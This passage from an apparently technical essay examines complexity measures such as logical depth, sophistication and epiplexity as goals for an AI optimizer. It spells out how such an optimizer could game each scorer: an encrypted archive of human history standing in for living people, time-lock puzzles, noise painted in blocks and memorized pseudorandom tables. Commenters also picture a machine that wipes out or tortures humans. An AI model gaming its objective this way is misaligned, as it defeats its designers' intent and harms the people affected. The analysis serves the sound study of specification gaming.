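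The author replied that human history is deep and so does not resemble a random pad, which overlooks that it can contain both kinds of information. But the author also agreed that something was seriously wrong with the formula, and later replaced it with

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

This measures how much computation human history saves. Static and keystreams score close to zero because both terms are small. In a follow-up post, the author compared two futures of equal depth, one that continues human culture and one covered in machinery unrelated to it. The first has a lower D(u/h) and therefore a higher score.

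The revised formula has a ceiling, though. In the original discussion, the author had stated as a rough rule that knowing a deep object w can reduce the depth of anything else by at most D(w). Applied to human history, this gives

g(u) ≤ D(h), approximately

A perfect copy of h reaches the ceiling at once, since its depth is D(h) and copying it takes almost no time. A thousand more years of civilisation would add about as much to D(u/h) as to D(u), so they would not raise the score. The formula therefore gives an optimizer no reason to prefer living people to an archive. One commenter asked why the machine would not scan everyone's brain, store the data in a secure facility and wipe out the living. The author compared this to freezing the sick until a cure exists and thought it still counted as preserving humanity.

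The archive doesn't have to be readable. Suppose the optimizer encrypts it with ChaCha20 and destroys the key. There is still a fast program that contains the 256-bit key and turns the encrypted archive back into h. The encrypted archive must therefore be almost as deep as h, with only about 4,300 bits less significance. It is also quick to compute from h, so its score is again close to the maximum, although nobody living in that universe could distinguish it from noise.

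Another commenter similarly predicted an optimizer that would repeatedly hash human history and fill the universe with the result. Repeated hashing would gain nothing, because the extra steps would count equally in both terms, but a single pass of encryption is enough.

Other objections concerned human welfare. One commenter asked whether the original formula could distinguish a future in which someone stubs a toe from one in which nobody does. If it can't rank such outcomes, nobody can test it on a weak AI first, because a small improvement in the score might make people worse off. The same commenter imagined a machine that tortures people because pain makes them think frantically. The author answered that the goal was survival, and that humanity can survive stubbed toes. The commenter found this answer suspicious, because preserving humanity requires ranking its survival above every alternative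 a powerful optimizer might invent, which is much harder than ranking two outcomes.

The author also suggested that the machine would be safe because computing depth is so hard that it would slow the machine to a halt. The commenter pointed out that this is true of any goal that is hard to compute. Because depth is so hard to compute, a working version would also have to estimate it.

### Estimating depth from the finished object

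Bennett explains that, in general, one can prove a deep object deep with exponential effort but cannot prove a shallow one shallow. To prove coin flips shallow, for example, one would have to show that no program much shorter than the flips themselves prints them. A keystream is easier to prove shallow if the optimizer hands over the key, because a 4,256-bit program can't be shortened by more than 4,256 bits, so running it settles whether the keystream is shallow at any significance level above that. Without the key, the scorer has no such proof and no fast way to find one. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" when it is hard to find a nearly shortest program for it from the object itself, so a keystream is cryptic as well as shallow.

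A scorer that treats everything random-looking as shallow would be right about coin flips and keystreams but wrong about some deep files. Suppose the optimizer takes a megabyte of keystream and applies a fixed, reversible scramble to the whole file a million times. At 15 milliseconds a pass, this takes about four hours. If the scramble has no shortcut, any much faster program that outputs the file must contain nearly all of it, so the file is deep. But the file still looks like coin flips. A reversible scramble turns coin flips into coin flips, so a fast test that could tell the scrambled file from coin flips would also break the cipher, with four more hours of work. An efficient scorer must therefore give the four-hour file the same range of scores as a keystream that took 15 milliseconds.

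Refusing credit to random-looking files at least removes the profit from plain keystreams. But a secret can also make a shallow file look deep. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner described the necessary trick in 1996 as a way to lock a message for a set time. The optimizer picks two large secret primes and publishes their product N, a number of 2,048 bits. It then computes

b^(2^T) mod N

for some small number b, with T set to a billion. Without the primes, the best known method is to start with b and square it a billion times in a row, which takes about 17 minutes at a million squarings a second. With the primes, the optimizer can first reduce the huge exponent to one of about 2,048 bits, and it then needs only a few thousand multiplications.

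A megabyte holds about 3,900 such values, one for each of the first 3,900 primes used as b. The optimizer can compute them all in about ten seconds. The file is shallow by Bennett's definition, because a fast program that stores the two prime factors of N is no longer than one that stores N. The scorer would have to factor N to find that fast program. Given only N and the formula, it has a short program for the file, but that program would run for 45 days, and every fast program it can find contains the values in full. The file therefore appears deep to the scorer, which can confirm any single value in 17 minutes.

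## Measures that count structure and leave out noise

A keystream gets a high compression score because code length includes random detail. A designer could instead split a file's description into two parts, one for its regularities and one for its random detail, and score only the regularities. Coin flips would then score close to zero, and so would keystreams, because the cipher's security prevents any efficient scorer from treating the two differently. Logical depth also gives noise a low score, but it measures computing time, whereas the measures in this section count bits of structure.

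### The two-part code

The split comes from statistics. The minimum description length principle chooses a model H for data x by minimising a sum:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) + log₂(1/P(x|H)) ]

L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model. The other term is the number of bits it takes to store the data using the model's probabilities. For a million flips of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the model takes a few dozen bits and the data takes about 469,000. A compression-based score would be about 469,000, while a score for structure would count only the few dozen bits in the model.

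Sophistication, an idea that goes back to Kolmogorov, applies this split to a single string and allows every possible model. In the version that Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, describe, a model is a finite set S of strings that contains x. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and stops, and picking x out of the list takes another log₂|S| bits. Then

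soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program that lists a set S containing x, counting only sets that give a nearly shortest description of x. For a string of zeros, S can contain that string alone, and for n coin flips it can be the set of all n-bit strings, which a very short program lists. Sophistication never exceeds K(x) by more than a constant, so a ChaCha20 keystream scores at most about 4,300 bits. Effective complexity, a closely related measure that Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed in 1996, is the length of a short description of an ensemble in which the object is typical.

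An optimizer with a short program cannot game exact sophistication, even if the program makes random choices. If the program outputs an n-bit string x, then the program and on the order of log n extra bits are enough to describe the set of all outputs about as likely as x. The string is almost certainly a typical member of that set, so its sophistication is low. But Aaronson and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to anything that simple laws and chance can produce, including a cup of coffee with tendrils of cream. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to construct one is a diagonal argument that doesn't resemble any physical process.

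Sophistication is also harder to approximate than K(x), because estimating it requires searching over models and, for each model, over ways to specify x. It is also sensitive to c, since a slightly larger c can reduce the score of some strings from nearly n to a constant. One remedy is to minimise c + soph_c(x) over all c, but no program can compute this minimum either.

### Compressing a smoothed image

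For their experiments, Aaronson and colleagues used apparent complexity, a cruder measure that a computer can evaluate. It is the compressed size of an image after smoothing has removed the fine random detail. They wanted to show that a cup of coffee is simple when the cream lies on top, complex while the two liquids mix, and simple again once they are mixed, although its entropy only rises.

The simulated cup of coffee was a square grid that started with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version, each step swapped a random pair of neighbouring cells that held different liquids. In the other, every cream particle moved one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles could share a cell. To score a grid's complexity, the program replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it, rounded the averages to three levels (mostly coffee,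 mixed, mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip. The compressed size of the original grid was used to estimate entropy.

In both versions, the entropy estimate rose, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Peak entropy grew with the grid's area, while peak complexity grew only with its side length.

Part of this complexity came from the rounding. Where the mixture changes gradually from coffee to cream, some row of cells lies at the border between two levels, and tiny fluctuations push its cells to one side or the other. gzip then has to record a random pattern that the smoothing should have removed. Aaronson and colleagues switched to seven levels and set each cell to the most common level in its row if the two levels were at most one apart. The peak almost disappeared in the version where particles move independently, which agreed with their proof that a smoothed picture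 of that version almost always has a description of about log₂ n + log₂ t bits after t steps on a grid of side n. The peak remained in the version with swaps, which they took as evidence of real complexity.

A few days after the paper appeared, the probability theorist Brent Werness found that this conclusion was wrong. Aaronson explains in an update to a blog post, also called *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, that a 2009 result by Liggett implies that apparent complexity stays small in the version with swaps too. The remaining peak was probably also rounding noise. Aaronson still defends the measure and the general idea, but the simulation does not illustrate them.

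Noise got past the smoothing by accident in this case, but an optimizer could arrange it on purpose. Suppose the scorer averages over squares of 25 by 25 cells and rounds to three levels, and the image has 8,000 by 1,000 cells. A keystream with one bit per cell averages out to an even grey and scores close to zero. But the optimizer can use each bit of keystream to paint a whole block of 25 by 25 cells black or white. The average at the centre of each block is then exactly 0 or 1, so all 12,800 bits survive the smoothing, and no fast compressor can store them in noticeably less space. The program that paints the image still takes about 5,000 bits, and the gap between the two figures grows with the size of the image. Real coin flips painted in blocks would score just as high, because smoothing removes only noise that is finer than the squares it averages over.

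### Time limits on the model

Sophistication gives no credit to anything a short program can make, partly because its definition lets programs run for as long as they like. Aaronson (2011), in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, had already proposed a measure with time limits, under the name "complextropy". The complextropy of an n-bit string x is the length of the shortest program that meets two conditions:

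- It runs in n log n steps and outputs a nearly uniform random member of a set S that contains x.
- Any program that reconstructs x in n log n steps, with access to random samples from S, has at least log₂|S| − c bits.

Without the limit on sampling, the score would never become large, because a program could contain the starting state of the coffee cup, the mixing rule and the number of steps t, and then simulate all t steps. Its length would be log₂ t bits plus a constant. The limit on reconstruction is there because a fast sampling program can only approximate the right set. With unlimited time, a reconstruction program could probably exploit the mismatch to describe x in fewer than log₂|S| − c bits, and the score would then probably keep rising after the liquids had mixed. A cipher with a fixed key is a deterministic system with no true randomness, and Aaronson writes in *In Defense of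 Kolmogorov Complexity* that limits on resources seem essential for such systems.

A keystream would have low exact complextropy, because a program of about 4,000 bits can sample from the set of all keystreams by drawing a random key and running the cipher. But Aaronson expects complextropy to be intractable even to approximate, which is why the experiments used smoothing.

Finzi and colleagues show that a more obvious repair, keeping the definition of sophistication but comparing descriptions with K^t(x) instead of K(x), fails. The model can then be a small interpreter that runs the remainder as a program and stops it at the time limit. The remainder can hold the shortest program that produces x within that limit, including all of x's structure, so every string has a sophistication of at most a constant. The original definition avoids this problem because it requires a model to halt on every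 input, which an interpreter without a time limit does not do.

### Epiplexity

The measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, epiplexity, limits the running time of the model. It applies to a source of data, which they treat as a random n-bit string X. A permitted model is a program P that can do two things within T(n) steps: compute the probability P(x) of any given string, and draw a random string from the same distribution. Let P* be the permitted program that minimises

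|P| + E[ log₂(1/P(X)) ]

where E is the average over X, and the shorter program wins a tie. The two parts of the minimum are then

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity
H_T(X) = E[ log₂(1/P*(X)) ], the time-bounded entropy

In machine learning, X is usually a whole data set. The limit T applies to running the program P* but not to finding it.

Their Theorem 9 covers pseudorandom data. Let G stretch a random k-bit seed U_k to n bits, and let ε be the largest gap that an efficient test can achieve. For polynomial time limits,

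n − 2 − nε < H(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c
S(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε

The lower bound on H is the earlier limit on how many bits an efficient probability model can save. The bound on S follows from it. A tiny program can give all n-bit strings equal probability, so the total S + H is at most n + c bits. The remainder, H, takes nearly n of those bits, which leaves almost none for the model, S.

The theorem assumes a random seed. For one fixed seed, X has only one possible value, and its epiplexity is at most about 4,300 bits, the length of the program that prints it. A plain keystream therefore has very little epiplexity whether the seed is random or fixed.

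Proving that any source scores high is much harder. If suitably secure one-way functions exist, some sequence of sources has an epiplexity of at least a constant times log n (Theorem 10). For a megabyte, log₂ n is only 23, and Finzi and colleagues concede that logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they see in natural data. The proof also gives no explicit example.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function F_K, a function with a secret m-bit key K that no efficient test can tell from a random function. The source outputs a random x followed by F_K(x). A program that stores the key models this source perfectly. Any one short program can come close for only a negligible share of keys, since otherwise it could be used to tell F_K from a random function. There are only about 2m programs of up to log₂ m bits, so for some key none of them comes close to the program that stores the key,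 and the best model must be longer.

The bound is only logarithmic because the usual definition of security allows an attacker's advantage to shrink only slightly faster than any inverse polynomial. If the advantage were exponentially small, the same count would give an epiplexity proportional to the key length.

### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information ends up in them. They count the bits needed to replay the training, because counting the bits in the weights would give far too high an estimate, especially for a large network with little training data.

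Suppose a network trains on the examples Z_0, Z_1 and so on, one at a time. Before each update, the current network P_i encodes the next example in log₂(1/P_i(Z_i)) bits. A decoder that starts from the same network can recover the example, make the same update and finally arrive at the same trained network P_M. This code contains the examples as well as the network, so Finzi and colleagues subtract what the examples would cost under the trained network:

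|P| ≈ Σ_i [ log₂(1/P_i(Z_i)) − log₂(1/P_M(Z_i)) ]

On a graph of the loss during training, this measure is the area between the curve and its final level. With noise, the loss never falls, so the area is zero. With a trivial pattern, the loss falls at once, so the area is small. A long, slow decline gives a large area.

Finzi and colleagues call this estimate useful but not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not give a bound on the difference, and it does not show that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. They also use a more careful method, requential coding, in which a student network trains on samples from a teacher network. Each step adds roughly the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, and the total is the length of an explicit code for the student. This method is 2 to 10 times slower and usually gives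 an estimate several times smaller, but it ranks data sets in much the same order.

By the requential estimate, ordinary English text contained more structure than records of chess games, and small photographs contained the least. More than 99 percent of the information in the photographs was random.

### A table of pseudorandom bytes

Theorem 9 concerns a keystream that the learner sees once. An optimizer can get around it by repeating the data.

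ChaCha20 can expand a 256-bit seed into a table of 65,536 bytes. Each training example consists of a random position in the table, which takes 16 bits, and the byte there. The positions never become predictable, so they add nothing to the area under the curve. A learner that memorizes perfectly needs 8 bits to encode a byte the first time it sees that position and none after that.

After i examples, a share of about e^(−i/65,536) of the positions is still new. The average loss on the byte therefore starts at 8 bits, falls to about 2.9 after 65,536 examples, and is practically zero after a million. Every entry has then cost 8 bits once, so the area is

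65,536 × 8 = 524,288 bits

Measured from the loss curve, the table generated from a 256-bit seed thus has 524,288 bits of structure. No efficient learner could noticeably lower this figure while still learning the whole table, because the bytes it has not yet seen look random to it. A real network would probably need to see each entry several times, which would make the area larger. With 24-bit positions, the same seed would generate a table of about 17 million bytes, and the measured structure would rise to 134 million bits.

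Exact epiplexity is less than a hundredth of the estimate. If the seed is fixed, a program containing the cipher and the seed can compute every byte, and filling the table takes about a million operations. The program is about 4,300 bits long and leaves only the positions to store. Random positions take at least 16 bits each under any model, so the best model cannot be longer than this program.

If the seed is random and each data set therefore comes from a new table, a short program can assign equal probability to every byte value at a position it hasn't seen and repeat the known byte at a position it has. Exact epiplexity is then a small constant, and the 524,288 bits belong to the time-bounded entropy. The estimate includes them in the model because it is based on a trained network, which has to store the table in its weights.

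Requential coding does not solve the problem. Anyone with the code for the student can rebuild the student, query it at every position and read off the whole table. If the code were noticeably shorter than 524,288 bits, the method would compress keystreams efficiently, which would break the cipher.

A table of real coin flips would give the same loss curve, but even its exact epiplexity would be fragile. A program can contain the table, or it can leave each byte to be encoded in the remainder the first time it appears. Either way the total is about 524,288 bits, so a difference of a few bits between the two totals determines whether the table counts as structure or noise.

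The optimizer needs far less computing for this trick than the scorer, which has to train a network. The seed might not even have to be secret, since ordinary training would probably not teach the network to run ChaCha20. Secrecy could matter against a learner that can write and run programs. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to market data, notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. For the same to happen with the table, the learner would need the seed as well as the code.

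Optimizing the estimate directly is awkward, though. Direct gradient-based training needs a differentiable signal that takes little compute for each batch of data, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) observes that neither method naturally gives one. But reinforcement learning needs only a score, and it has trained image generators to maximize JPEG file size.

### Simple rules with much to learn

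Finzi and colleagues also experimented with very simple programs whose output scores high. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the rule. The researchers trained transformers to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Behaviour | Estimated structure | Time-bounded entropy |
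|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | low | high |
| 54 | moving patterns that collide | high | medium |

Rule 54 produces "gliders", small patterns that travel along the row and change when they meet. The loss kept falling slowly during training, and Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the networks learning more about these patterns.

Here too, exact epiplexity would be low, because a short program could make perfect predictions well within the time limit. A direct simulation takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, far less work than one pass through even the smallest network in the experiment. The high estimate reflects what transformers learn easily, not only their computing power. Finzi and colleagues allow for this by noting that one can restrict the definition to a particular class of models. They expect the choice of architecture to matter little in most cases,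 but with rule 54 it accounts for nearly the whole score.

In another of their experiments, some networks had to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, while others wrote out the row after every fourth step. As the computing budget grew, the estimated structure rose for the direct networks. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows gave the shorter total description, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself, and the estimate dropped abruptly.

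Hiding a few input bits can also raise the estimate. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting bits from the network. The network learned to work out the hidden bits from the part of the result it had already seen. The training required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, and the estimated structure grew too. An optimizer could therefore score higher by hiding a few bits that the learner can recover with effort. If it hid a 256-bit cipher key instead, the learner could not recover the key and the output would look like noise to it.

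Whether such scores count as gaming depends on what the measure is for. Rule 54's score is as misleading as the table's if the designer wants objects that have no short description, but the case for rule 54 is better if the designer wants data that teach a limited learner something useful. Finzi and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which networks trained on rules of this type did better on later tasks than networks trained on other rules.

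Their own chess experiment also supports this. They trained networks on the same games in two formats, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict and raised the estimated structure. After further training, the board-first networks did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

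kothasuhas, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a sympathetic explanation of the measure, gives mathematics as an example. A short program can list every theorem that a proof checker accepts, by trying all possible texts. A reader with limited time still has a great deal to learn from mathematics, so a short generating program does not make the structure worthless.

The memorized table has no such use, because knowing its bytes does not help with any other data. The estimate does not reflect this difference. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content and does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. A designer could add a test on other tasks, similar to Mittal and Gupta's audit data, and reward only structure that improves the results. The table would then get no reward, and the reward for rule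 54 would depend on how much its patterns help with the tasks the designer chose.
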